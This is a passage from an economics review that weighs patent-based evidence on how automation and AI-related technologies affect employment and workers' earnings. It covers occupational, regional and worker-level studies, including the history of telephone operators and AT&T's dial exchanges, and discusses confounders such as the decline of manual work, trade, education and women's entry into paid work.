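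Breakthroughs seem to lead to more invention. Across 119 technology classes, a class with 10 percent more breakthroughs had about 4 percent more patents two decades later, holding its other earlier patents fixed. Current patenting had no link with breakthroughs in the following decade (−0.02, with a standard error of 0.02), which makes it less likely that breakthroughs simply occur in fields that are already growing.

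With the instrument, the automation estimate for 1940 to 2018 nearly doubles, from −2.27 (0.27) to −4.02 (0.62), and the augmentation estimate nearly triples, from 1.51 (0.21) to 4.37 (0.93). The authors think the ordinary estimates are too small mainly because imprecise text matching adds random error to the scores, which weakens their measured link with employment. They conclude that both effects are causal.

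That conclusion depends on old breakthroughs affecting employment only by leading to newer patents. But if an old breakthrough was adopted slowly, it could still be causing job losses itself. The method would attribute those losses to the newer patents, making the estimates with the instrument too large.

The instrument doesn't produce a true forecast either. For employment change from 1980 to 2018, it uses breakthroughs from about 1960 to 1998, nearly half of which came after 1980. Because identifying a breakthrough also requires ten years of later patents, an observer in 1980 could have used only those from the 1960s.

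### AI-related patents and routine work

The evidence on AI-related patents is more mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, a 2023 report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma and Sousa compared patent titles with task descriptions for 261 US occupations and added up each occupation's exposure from 1976 to 2019. They then related this total to the percentage change in employment from 1990 to 2019.

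They allowed the link to depend on how routine an occupation is:

employment change = a × exposure + b × routineness + c × (exposure × routineness) + error

Exposure and routineness are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimate *a* is therefore the link between exposure and employment growth in an occupation of average routineness, and *c* is how much that link changes with each additional standard deviation of routineness. One standard deviation is about the difference between an industrial machine repairer and a cashier. The table gives some of the results in percentage points of employment growth over the 29 years.

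| Patents | Link at average routineness (*a*) | Change per standard deviation more routine (*c*) | Link two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology | 5 (5) | −5 (4) | −5 |
| Language processing | 20 (8) | −18 (8) | −16 |
| Speech recognition | 17 (4) | −14 (4) | −11 |
| Computer vision | −2 (7) | −12 (7) | −26 |
| Machine learning | 9 (12) | −4 (8) | 1 |

More exposure to language-processing patents goes with faster growth in occupations of average routineness, but slower growth in very routine ones. Sytsma and Sousa take this as a sign that the same technology can replace some workers and make others more productive.

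The evidence for a difference between routine and other occupations is stronger than the evidence for losses in the routine ones. The language-processing figure of −16 is the sum of 20 and twice −18. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is about 18, so the true figure could easily be zero. Running the equation for nine sets of patents also gave many chances to find a link by luck. Language processing and speech recognition match many of the same occupations, including captioners and special education teachers, so their results aren't separate confirmations. Schools also hire special education teachers for many reasons that have little to do with speech software.

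Patent exposure adds little to a forecast based on routineness. A one-standard-deviation increase in routineness is associated with about 25 percentage points less employment growth, whichever patents are in the equation. The adjusted R², which allows for the number of variables, is 0.11 with all patents and at most 0.15 with patents for only one kind of AI. Coelli and Borland found a similar result when they tested the Frey and Osborne scores.

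The timing also rules out a causal reading. A speech recognition patent from 2018 counts toward exposure but can't have affected employment growth in the 1990s. The task descriptions come from a 2022 database, so they may omit work that machines had already taken over. Sytsma and Sousa call their results correlational.

*New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) also found that, on average, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment. It studied detailed occupations in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. One of its measures of exposure was Webb's, developed for the United States. AI patents match many high-skilled tasks, and skilled occupations may have grown for other reasons, so the increase doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

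### Patents from twenty years earlier

*Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (Meindl, Frank and Mendonça, 2021) comes closer to testing whether old patents predict later employment. It relates US occupations' job growth from 2012 to 2018 to their exposure to patents from different years. Patents from 1992, twenty years before the growth period began, gave the largest estimates.

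Higher exposure was generally associated with lower employment growth, and the difference in growth was larger between highly and very highly exposed occupations than between slightly and moderately exposed ones. The large estimates for 1992 patents suggest a delay of about two decades between patenting and employment change, in line with Kogan and colleagues' census estimates.

This is weak evidence about the exact delay. Because exposure persists, small errors can determine which year has the largest estimate. The outcome also covers only six years, all during a long economic expansion. The task descriptions date from 2012, so a task that machines had eliminated by then could no longer match a 1992 patent. The authors call for tests with more detailed data and caution that their equation leaves out several ways automation affects employment.

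### Local employment in the United States

Studies of whole regions can count the jobs that technology creates outside the occupations it affects. Mann and Püttmann (2021), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, studied 722 US commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. They classified 560 patents by hand as automation or not, then used these to train a program that classified all 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2014. Automation patents rose from 23 percent of the total in 1976 to 59 percent in 2014.

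The study assigned patents to the industries likely to use them, then to zones according to each zone's mix of industries. A zone with many car factories thus has high exposure if many automation patents are for car factories, wherever the inventors live. The outcome is the change over five years in the share of the population with a job.

Local conditions could affect both patenting and employment. To reduce this problem, Mann and Püttmann used an instrument based on patents from universities, governments, public research institutes and foreign inventors, who have less reason to respond to US labor markets. A foreign company that exports machines to the United States might still respond to demand there, so the instrument does not rule out the problem entirely.

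Total employment rose more in zones with more automation patents, and the effect was statistically significant. According to the authors' Cato Institute summary of the published paper, the gains came entirely from services, and manufacturing workers did not benefit. Zones where manufacturing involved more repetitive tasks had worse results, including lower wages. The overall effect became less positive over time.

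In an earlier draft, Mann and Püttmann (2018) reported a less favorable result for manufacturing, where employment fell, but growth in services more than made up for the loss. They found a gain in total employment in both versions, so that result has firmer support than any particular claim about factory jobs.

### Digital technologies in European regions

Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, also found a gain in total employment. They covered 320 regions in 32 European countries from 2012 to 2019. They identified 40 technologies, including machine learning, 3D printing and mobile payments, from 190,714 groups of related patents filed between 2012 and 2021. They scored how closely each technology matched each industry and combined these scores with each region's 2010 mix of industries, so later changes in local employment don't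 affect a region's score.

The instrument for exposure is the same measure recalculated without European patents. This assumes that American or Chinese inventors are unlikely to be responding to employment in a particular European region. It also assumes that regions with more exposed industries had no other changes in the same years that affected employment. That is a strong assumption for 2012 to 2019, when some European economies were still recovering from a debt crisis.

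A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the share of the population with a job by 0.963 percentage points, or about one more worker per hundred people. The effect differed by skill level.

| Workers | Change in employment as a share of population, percentage points | Percentage change in employment share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.963 | 1.83 |
| Low-skilled | 0.527 | 4.46 |
| Middle-skilled | −0.297 | −1.29 |
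| High-skilled | 0.704 | 4.71 |

The low-skilled gain is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is much less certain than the overall gain. Women and people aged 15 to 24 gained more than men and older workers. Employment grew most in information, professional and support services. It fell in agriculture, manufacturing, finance and public services.

Prytkova and colleagues also estimated the effect of each technology while controlling for the others. Industrial robots, machine learning and mobile payments lowered total employment, tending to reduce low- and middle-skilled work and increase high-skilled work. E-learning, remote monitoring and 3D printing raised total employment but tended to reduce high-skilled work. The researchers suggest, for instance, that e-learning can replace skilled trainers and that 3D printing lets less specialized workers make prototypes that once required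 an engineer.

These differences help explain why research on robots alone often finds job losses while research on many technologies finds gains. Both findings can be correct if firms adopt several technologies together and some of the others create enough jobs to offset the losses from robots. But the data can't show whether the gains will last, because the patents and the employment changes come from almost the same years.

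### How an occupation can shrink while its region gains jobs

Suppose two regions each have 10,000 adults, of whom 6,000 work as assemblers or service workers. Region A has far more assemblers than region B. Machines replace 15 percent of the assemblers in each region. Factories in region A become more profitable, and their owners and remaining workers spend more in local shops and restaurants, which hire more people.

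| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers in region A | 2,000 | 1,700 | −300 |
| Service workers in region A | 4,000 | 4,400 | +400 |
| Assemblers in region B | 500 | 425 | −75 |
| Service workers in region B | 5,500 | 5,575 | +75 |
| Adults with jobs in region A | 60% | 61% | +1 point |
| Adults with jobs in region B | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Across both regions, the number of assemblers falls by 15 percent and the number of service workers rises by 5 percent, so comparing occupations shows a large loss from automation. Comparing regions shows a gain, because employment rises only in the region with more automation. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the assemblers who lose their jobs find work in services.

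In the European data, middle-skilled employment fell in more exposed regions while total employment rose. Autor and colleagues also distinguish between effects on occupations and effects on places, and say that their occupational results aren't directly comparable with Mann and Püttmann's regional ones.

Control variables widen the difference between occupational and regional estimates. Webb compares occupations within the same industry, as do Autor and colleagues, which removes any gain shared by the whole industry. If automation makes cars cheaper and car factories hire more staff of every kind, their estimates leave out that hiring. Regional studies include it, along with new jobs in other local businesses. Those jobs can also be outside technology firms. Esposito and Zhang found that firms started in 1977 or later held more than a quarter of employment by 1998 in 66 of the 84 industries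 they studied.

Migration can distort the results of regional studies. If people who lose their jobs move away, the share of the remaining population with a job can rise without anyone being hired. Regional studies also have their own missing intercept problem, because comparing regions leaves out any benefit that reaches all of them.

The choice of region or occupation doesn't explain every disagreement. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2024) also studied US commuting zones but found that exposure to AI lowered employment, mostly through services. Low-skilled and production workers had the largest losses, while the highest-paid workers and those in science and technology gained. They measured exposure by growth in AI-related jobs, which may reflect adoption more closely than patents do. They also studied only AI, while Mann and Püttmann covered all automation from 1976 to 2014.

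Mann and Püttmann also define automation more broadly than other researchers do. They include any device that carries out a process independently, such as a printer or adaptive cruise control, even if no worker used to perform that process. Autor and colleagues might therefore classify some of the patents behind Mann and Püttmann's employment gains as augmentation, or leave them out.

Among the studies of occupations, Sytsma and Sousa's result for all patents is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. The range within two standard errors of their estimate is about −5 to 15 percentage points over 29 years, while Liu and colleagues' estimates imply much larger losses over a similar period. One reason may be that Sytsma and Sousa control for routineness. If patents reduce employment mainly in routine occupations, this control can absorb part of the effect. They also measure employment change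 as a simple percentage, which can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so a few fast-growing occupations can strongly influence the result.

The table compares the studies that use patents, with standard errors in parentheses where they apply. Estimates in different units can't be ranked by size.

| Study | Patents | Employment change | Units compared and main controls | Main estimate | Gap |
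|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Robots or software, one score for all years | US, 1980–2010 | Occupations within industries | From the 25th to the 75th percentile: 9–18% lower employment share for robots, 7–11% for software | Not defined |
| Autor and colleagues, earlier period | Automation, 1940–1980 | US, 1940–1980 | Occupations within industries; augmentation | −1.47 (0.40) log points a decade per log unit | Same period |
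| Autor and colleagues, later period | Automation, 1980–2018 | US, 1980–2018 | Occupations within industries; augmentation | −3.86 (0.34) log points a decade per log unit | Same period |
| Sytsma and Sousa | Language processing, 1976–2019 | US, 1990–2019 | 261 occupations; routineness | 20 (8) percentage points per standard deviation at average routineness; 18 (8) lower for each standard deviation more routine | Patents continue to the end of the period |
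| Meindl and colleagues | Patents of different years, including 1992 | US, 2012–2018 | Occupations | Negative, with the largest estimates for 1992 patents | 20 years for 1992 patents |
| Mann and Püttmann | Automation, 1976–2014 | US, five-year changes | 722 commuting zones; instrument from patents less tied to US labor markets | Positive and statistically significant | Within five years |
| Prytkova and colleagues | 40 digital technologies, from 2012 | Europe, 2012–2019 | 320 regions; instrument from non-European patents | 0.963 percentage points more of the population in work per standard deviation | Same period |

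## Evidence from workers' records and single occupations

Counts of jobs by occupation or region can't show what happened to the people who held those jobs. Suppose an occupation shrinks from 1,000 workers to 900 in a decade. Employers may have dismissed 100 people, or 100 older workers may have retired earlier than planned. Or 400 people may have left for ordinary reasons, such as marriage or a better offer, and employers may have hired only 300 replacements. The census total is 900 in every case, but the last may have hurt nobody who was working at the start. People who leave may also do well elsewhere, as when a clerk becomes a manager.

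To tell these cases apart, researchers need either records that follow individual workers or an occupation for which they know when and where employers installed the machine.

### Earnings records for US workers

In the November 2025 revision of *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan and colleagues linked patents to the earnings that employers reported to the US Social Security Administration. They took each worker's occupation and education from a government survey of the same people. Their sample has about 2.8 million observations from 1981 to 2016, each covering one worker in one year. The workers were aged 25 to 55 and had been in fairly steady work. The median worker earned about $50,000 a year in 2015 dollars.

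The outcome is a worker's average earnings over the next five years compared with the previous three, adjusted for age. Workers stay in the data when they change employer, industry or occupation. Exposure depends on how closely an occupation's tasks match the breakthrough patents issued to firms in the worker's own industry that year, so a bookkeeper in an industry with many matching patents is more exposed than one in an industry with fewer. The main equation controls for anything that affected all bookkeepers, or everyone in the industry, in that year.

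A patent again counts as labor-saving if it matches routine tasks and labor-augmenting if it matches non-routine ones. For example, a patented process for copying genetic material is labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for laboratory technicians.

The table compares workers at the 90th percentile of exposure with workers at the median. The estimates are in log points of earnings over five years. Standard errors, calculated from the paper's t-statistics, are in parentheses.

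| Workers | Labor-saving exposure | Labor-augmenting exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.1 (0.3) | −1.3 (0.5) |
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.7) |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5 (0.3) | −1.7 (0.5) |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8 (0.4) | −1.8 (0.5) |
| Lowest-paid quarter of their occupation and industry | −2.1 (0.3) | −0.9 (0.6) |
| 75th to 95th percentile of pay | −2.3 (0.3) | −2.0 (0.6) |
| Top 5 percent of pay | −2.6 (0.6) | −4.6 (0.9) |

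The labor-saving loss is about $1,000 a year for the median worker. Measuring earnings over ten years instead of five gives an estimate of −2.4, so workers didn't quickly make up the loss. An instrument that predicts patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields gives a similar estimate, −2.3. The average labor-augmenting loss is less certain, because the instrument's estimate is −1.2, with a standard error of about 0.9.

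With the instrument, labor-saving losses are 1.1 points larger for workers aged 45 to 55 than for those aged 25 to 35, a difference nearly three times its standard error. Kogan and colleagues' description of the loss as essentially unrelated to age is therefore a little too strong, although the middle age group loses least, so losses do not rise steadily with age. Losses are also similar for workers with and without a college degree, and occur in both manual and cognitive occupations.

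Labor-augmenting patents have much more uneven effects, with losses mainly among white-collar, older and highly paid workers. The proposed explanation is that part of a worker's skill is specific to one generation of technology. An architect who is unusually good at estimating building costs by hand earns more than other architects, but that advantage shrinks when software does the estimating and everyone has to learn the software. In occupations based on dealing with people, neither kind of exposure had much effect on earnings.

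#### Job loss

An average loss of 2 percent could mean small losses for everyone or large losses for a few. To find out which, Kogan and colleagues counted workers who left their employer within five years and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth. About 17.8 percent of workers met both conditions, and the higher labor-saving exposure raised that share by 1.1 percentage points.

Earnings for this group fell by 94.5 log points on average, or about 61 percent. Multiplying 94.5 by 0.011 gives about 1.0, which is half of the average loss of 2.1, so much of the harm fell on a small number of people. The exact share is uncertain because the records don't include why people left their jobs. Someone who quit to care for a parent and then earned much less is also counted as having lost a job.

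Labor-augmenting exposure raised the chance of such a loss by 3.8 percentage points for the top 5 percent of earners but changed it little for the bottom three-quarters.

### How an occupation can gain jobs while its workers lose pay

Labor-augmenting patents are associated with lower earnings for existing workers but higher employment in the occupation. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 1,000 drafters earn an average of $50,000 when new design software arrives. Five years later, 800 of them are still drafters, 200 have left for other work, and employers have hired 320 new drafters who know the software.

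| Group | People | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafters before | 1,000 | $50,000 | $50.0 million |
| Original drafters who stayed | 800 | $49,000 | $39.2 million |
| New drafters | 320 | $52,500 | $16.8 million |
| All drafters after | 1,120 | $50,000 | $56.0 million |
| Original drafters now in other work | 200 | $46,000 | $9.2 million |

A census would show that the occupation has grown by 12 percent and that its average pay is unchanged. But the original 1,000 drafters now earn an average of $48,400, 3.2 percent less than before.

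Kogan and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared census data on occupations within industries from 1980 to 2012. An increase in labor-augmenting exposure from the median to the 90th percentile was associated with 8.3 log points more employment over ten years and no clear change in average pay. People who moved into exposed jobs earned 2 to 4 percent more than similar existing workers had earned before. This last result rests on only about 57,500 observations. People choose which jobs to enter, so the newcomers may also have been more able in unmeasured ways.

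Labor-saving exposure was associated with a fall of 3.9 log points in employment over ten years, but only 0.7 in average pay. The individual records show a larger pay loss because they include people who left.

These estimates leave out benefits shared by everyone in an industry. In a comparison of industries within the same broad sector, a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's overall exposure went with 2.5 percent higher earnings for its workers, whatever their own exposure. The loss from labor-saving exposure in the same equation was 2.8 percent. A worker with high labor-saving exposure in an innovative industry might therefore roughly break even, while a colleague whose tasks matched no patents would gain.

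### Older and younger workers in the census

Liu and colleagues followed age groups in the census as they grew older and found that employment also fell among people already in exposed occupations. Fewer young entrants therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline.

Over twenty years, an additional standard deviation of mean exposure was associated with a loss of 15.4 log points (about 14 percent) for workers aged 26 to 45 and 34.7 log points (about 29 percent) for those aged 46 to 65. These estimates come from equations that leave out exposure concentration.

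Retirement could account for part of this contrast. Someone aged 46 to 65 is 66 to 85 twenty years later, so most of the older group will have stopped working regardless of technology. This affects the comparison only if retirement rates differ between occupations, which they may for two reasons. Many exposed occupations involve hard physical work, which people tend to give up earlier than desk work. The older workers in a declining occupation may also be closer to 65 at the start, because it has hired few people recently. Either difference would make the older group's estimate more negative even if the new patents had no effect.

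New machines can also cause early retirement, for example when a 58-year-old printer retires rather than learn a new typesetting system. This may do less harm than the dismissal of a 35-year-old with no pension.

Logarithms add to the contrast because they measure losses relative to the number of people who would otherwise have stayed. Suppose that, in an occupation with average exposure, 70 of every 100 younger workers and 20 of every 100 older workers would still be there after twenty years. The estimates then imply the following:

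- Younger workers: 70 × e^(−0.154) = 60, or 10 fewer per 100
- Older workers: 20 × e^(−0.347) = 14, or 6 fewer per 100

In this example, the older group has the larger estimate but loses fewer people.

The age pattern also changes when the equation includes exposure concentration. The employment gains associated with concentration are especially large for the youngest workers, so leaving it out makes the estimate for younger workers look milder. Younger workers may do better mainly because they can move more easily to tasks that the technology doesn't affect.

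The workers in Kogan and colleagues' data are at most 55 at the start of the five-year period, so retirement matters much less. Kogan and colleagues find a much smaller difference by age for labor-saving technology, though they measure earnings rather than whether people stay in the occupation. Capping Liu and colleagues' older group at age 60 would show how much of the age contrast comes from retirement.

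### The automatic telephone exchange

Earnings records don't show when an employer installed a machine. Kogan and colleagues date technology by the year its patent was granted, typically about three years after the application. For telephone operators, however, researchers know when the work was automated in each city.

Around 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone switchboard operators, and AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T replaced the operators who handled local calls with machines that callers controlled by turning a dial.

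The technology was already old by then. Almon Strowger received a US patent for an automatic exchange in 1891, and a few small independent companies soon adopted such systems. AT&T began trials in 1902 but found that the machines cost more and performed worse than operators. As its network grew, the number of possible connections rose much faster than the number of customers, and manual switching became more expensive. Better machines and rising labor needs eventually made automation worthwhile for AT&T.

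| Event | Year | Years after the 1891 patent |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T begins trials | 1902 | 11 |
| AT&T's engineers recommend automatic exchanges for large cities | 1917 | 26 |
| AT&T begins to adopt them | 1919 | 28 |
| 32 percent of AT&T's telephones have dial service | 1930 | 39 |
| 60 percent have dial service | 1940 | 49 |
| AT&T completes the change | 1978 | 87 |

Part of the delay came from how AT&T worked. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on call switching, so the company couldn't replace operators without changing much else. Even after a local company decided to automate an exchange, it usually needed two or three years to get regulators' approval, install equipment, hand out dial telephones and print new directories.

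The final step, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the machines. Similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, but Lowell, another mill city ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

#### Job losses after a cutover

Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the cutovers. They compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that automated by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The drop appeared within the first two years and did not fade later. The number of young operators had been growing before the cutovers.

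National totals look very different. The table uses their census counts, and its second row is the number of operators multiplied by the share who were young, white, American-born women.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Young, white, American-born women among them | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
| Operators in other industries | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
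| All operators | 140,400 | 204,900 | 193,900 |

During the 1920s, AT&T moved nearly a third of its telephones to dial service, yet the total number of operators rose by 46 percent. The network was still expanding, and hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. In the 1930s the total fell by only 5 percent, but the number of young women at telephone companies fell by 61 percent. Older women kept much of the remaining work, such as long-distance calls, which required more experience.

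The delay from patent to job loss was therefore about 33 years in Lawrence but about 48 in Lowell. The national total first fell between 1930 and 1940, 39 to 49 years after the patent. A study that related the patents of the 1890s to employment over the next ten or twenty years would have missed the loss. Once a city had automated, however, job losses followed almost immediately.

As with the barcode, the gap is shorter if it is measured from later patents, here those for the improved machines that AT&T eventually bought. The history supports a long delay between the original invention and its effects, but it doesn't provide a single lag to use in a regression.

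#### Existing operators

Most women changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to find in later censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by using family trees that people had built on a genealogy website. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and family status from the same neighborhoods.

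Ten years later, operators whose city had automated were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators than those whose city had not. This difference is much smaller than the 50 to 80 percent fall in jobs for young women because most operators would have left anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T's records.

The women who had stayed in the job longest lost the most. After a cutover, operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working in any job. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Operators who were still working had typically moved to occupations that paid about 5 percent less, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. The pay figures use women's typical pay in each occupation in 1940, so they leave out any loss of pay within the same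 occupation.

A government survey from the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 had returned to the telephone company, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

#### Young women who came later

Women who reached working age after a cutover seem to have adjusted much better. Among those aged 16 to 25, the share working as telephone company operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job changed by only 0.03 points. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs at similar pay, or restaurant jobs that usually paid less. The shift toward lower-paying occupations was clearest among those aged 16 to 20.

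The evidence that overall employment held up is imprecise. The standard error is 0.43, so the range within two standard errors runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, which includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The growth of secretarial and restaurant work is stronger evidence that women found alternatives, because both increases are more than two standard errors from zero.

Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who would otherwise have become operators. They found no clear fall in young women's wages, but their data can't rule out changes of 10 percent in either direction. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, however, young women's employment did fall after cutovers.

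### How far one occupation generalizes

The case of telephone operators is unusually good evidence that a machine caused job losses. The machine did a task operators had done, the losses began when a city started using it, and similar cities without it kept their operators. In a national comparison of occupations, a fall in the number of operators could also come from weaker demand for calls or from women choosing other work.

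But the features that make the evidence clear also make the case unusual. One company controlled most of the country's telephones and could eliminate a city's local switching jobs in minutes. Employment would fall more slowly where shops buy scanners one at a time, and it might not fall at all where a tool helps with only some of a worker's tasks. The occupation also relied on young women who usually stayed for a short time, so much of the reduction could come from hiring fewer of them, while employers elsewhere might have to dismiss workers. Demand for office workers was also growing quickly.

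Feigenbaum and Gross argue that people who have invested most in an occupation suffer most from its automation, while later generations have time to choose other work, and they expect this to apply more widely. The evidence from other settings is mixed. Kogan and colleagues find that labor-saving technology hurts workers of all ages in their US data. They also cite European studies of robots and other automation. Two found losses for production workers, especially older ones, while another found that existing workers' earnings rose and new entrants did worse.

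## Other explanations for the link

The telephone cutovers let researchers compare the same city before and after a machine arrived. The census estimates for all occupations don't include dates when machines arrived, so the exposed occupations may have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to the patents.

If exposure and a confounder are both in standard deviations, the distortion that the confounder causes follows a simple formula:

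estimate = effect of the technology + (effect of the confounder × its correlation with exposure)

Suppose a confounder lowers employment growth by 5 log points a decade per standard deviation and has a correlation of 0.6 with exposure. It then biases the estimate by −3 log points for each decade it operates. If it operates for fifty years, it adds −3 to every later-window estimate and −15 to the cumulative estimate after five decades. If it operates only in the first decade, it does not affect later-window estimates but adds −3 to every cumulative estimate. A longer gap therefore removes only the bias from temporary confounders, and only in later-window estimates.

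Liu and colleagues tested for several confounders by adding controls to their equation. The table shows the resulting same-period estimates for mean exposure, in log points per standard deviation, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Equation | Mean exposure alone, ten years | Mean exposure alone, twenty years | With concentration, ten years | With concentration, twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
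| Main equation | −8.0 (1.2) | −14.0 (2.2) | −13.2 (1.9) | −21.0 (3.3) |
| Adding initial shares of manual and cognitive tasks | −3.6 (1.7) | −3.3 (3.0) | −7.1 (2.5) | −5.6 (4.2) |
| Adding the occupation's growth in the previous decade | −5.8 (1.2) | −11.5 (2.0) | −11.6 (2.3) | −21.9 (3.6) |
| Within the same industry and decade, from 1910 | −4.3 (1.2) | −7.3 (2.3) | −8.4 (2.1) | −15.3 (3.5) |

### The long decline of manual work

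Manual occupations have been losing employment share to office and service work for more than a century. Patents match manual tasks more often than other tasks, so anything else that reduced manual work, such as people spending more of their income on services, makes the estimate too negative. Because the decline has lasted so long, its effect should grow with the gap in the cumulative estimate and should not fade in later-window estimates.

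This is the most damaging of the checks. With mean exposure alone, controlling for an occupation's initial mix of tasks reduces the estimate by about 55 percent over ten years and 76 percent over twenty. The ten-year estimate is still just over two standard errors from zero, but the twenty-year one is only about one standard error away. Liu and colleagues say that the estimates "shrink modestly" and remain significantly different from zero, which understates the change and is wrong for twenty years. (The appendix table prints some of these columns under the wrong heading, but the number of observations shows which are which.)

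Controlling for an occupation's share of manual tasks removes 4.4 log points over ten years and 10.7 over twenty. A steady decline in manual work would produce roughly this pattern, since its effect would about double in twice the time. But machines that replaced manual workers would produce it too. If tractors and looms are the reason manual occupations shrank, comparing only occupations with the same share of manual tasks (machinists with bricklayers, for example, but not with lawyers) discards much of the real effect.

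The control may also remove too little of the confounding, because the shares come from the generated task lists and measure a job's manual content imprecisely. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimate with this control. Much of the evidence for a twenty-year loss comes from comparing manual occupations with other occupations, which differ from them in many ways besides their patents.

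### Shrinking industries and foreign competition

Farms, mines and factories employ many people in highly exposed occupations. If these industries shrink because people's incomes and tastes change, the exposed occupations shrink with them and the estimate becomes too negative. Such shifts last for decades, so leaving a longer gap between the patents and the employment change doesn't solve the problem.

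One check compares occupations only within the same industry, such as machinists with bookkeepers in the steel industry. Its ten-year estimate is −4.3, about half the size of the main estimate. The estimate is nearly the same, −4.2, when each industry's growth is not allowed to change from decade to decade. But the check also leaves out the years before 1910 and counts each pair of an occupation and an industry as one observation, so clerks, who work in almost every industry, count many more times than weavers. Industry trends may therefore explain only part of the difference from the main estimate.

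Liu and colleagues compare periods using equations that control for trends in broad sectors and for patenting in each industry. With mean exposure alone, these controls shrink the ten-year estimate from −4.7 to −1.9 (standard error 2.3) for 1910 to 1970, and from −11.4 to −6.0 (standard error 1.3) for 1960 to 2020. The ten-year link within sectors is therefore clear in the later period. In the earlier period, it is clear only when the equation also includes exposure concentration, which makes the estimate −10.0 (standard error 3.4).

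Comparing workers within an industry can also hide real effects. If new looms make cloth so cheap that mills need fewer workers of every kind, this comparison attributes the shared loss to an industry trend instead of to the looms.

Suppliers abroad can often do the same factory work that machines can, so imports and offshoring probably make the estimate too negative. This bias depends more on which years the employment change covers than on how long after the patents it is measured. US imports were much smaller relative to the economy before 1970 than in the following decades, so trade can't explain the losses linked to exposure in the first half of the century. But import competition grew strongest thirty or forty years after the patents of the 1960s, so part of what looks like a long-delayed effect of those patents in a later-window estimate could be an effect of trade.

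The comparison within industries removes the effect of import competition when it affects everyone in an industry equally, as when a furniture factory closes. It doesn't remove the effect of offshoring selected jobs, as when a clothing firm moves its sewing abroad but keeps its designers at home. None of the checks uses a direct measure of imports or offshoring. Adding one would need care, because inventions in shipping and telecommunications made much of the offshoring possible.

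### Rising education

As more Americans finished high school and college, employers could fill more jobs that require education. For most of the century, these occupations were less exposed to automation patents than manual ones, so their growth would make the estimated effect of patents on employment too negative. Because schooling changes over generations, this bias could persist across even the longest gap in the data between patents and later employment change.

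Estimates by Liu and colleagues suggest that such forces were strong. Between 1910 and 1960, employment grew 4.0 percentage points a year faster in the occupations with the most educated workers than in those with the least. Their equations account for 1.1 points of that gap. Between 1980 and 2020, the gap was 2.0 points, of which the equations account for 0.9. Most of the earlier gap must therefore have come from something other than measured exposure, and they suggest that government support for education after the Second World War contributed.

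The direction of the bias may have changed since then. Software patents match many of the tasks that educated workers do. If the supply of graduates keeps these workers' occupations growing while software takes over some of the work, the estimate will be too close to zero. The control for task shares should pick up part of the effect of education, because educated workers do more cognitive tasks, but none of the checks controls for education itself.

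### Women's entry into paid work

Women took many of the new jobs in offices, schools and hospitals over the twentieth century. Those jobs had fairly low exposure, so women's entry also tends to make the estimate too negative. This bias should be smaller in recent decades, because occupations with many women outgrew those with few by only 0.8 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2020, compared with 2.4 points between 1950 and 1990.

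To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only the men in each occupation. The table compares the estimates from equations with mean exposure alone.

| Period | All workers, ten years | Men, ten years | All workers, twenty years | Men, twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1920 | −6.3 (2.6) | −4.3 (2.6) | −4.1 (4.1) | −0.9 (4.1) |
| 1910–1970 | −4.7 (2.0) | −3.2 (2.0) | −13.6 (3.7) | −11.1 (3.6) |
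| 1960–2020 | −11.4 (1.4) | −9.8 (1.4) | −21.4 (3.0) | −18.4 (2.9) |

The estimates for men are between 1.5 and 3.2 log points smaller. After 1960 the difference is small, and women's entry can't explain the link. In the two earlier periods, the ten-year estimates for men are less than two standard errors from zero, but the twenty-year estimate for 1910 to 1970 is still clearly different from zero.

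Counting only men doesn't fully remove the influence of women's work. Employers replaced many male clerks with women, which reduced the number of men in some less exposed occupations and would push the men-only estimate toward zero. Household machines also complicate the comparison because they gave women more time for paid work. Liu and colleagues match a washing machine patent to laundresses, for example. If washing machines reduced demand for laundresses and also allowed more women to take office jobs, comparing the two occupations would combine both effects, even though the machines replaced only laundresses.

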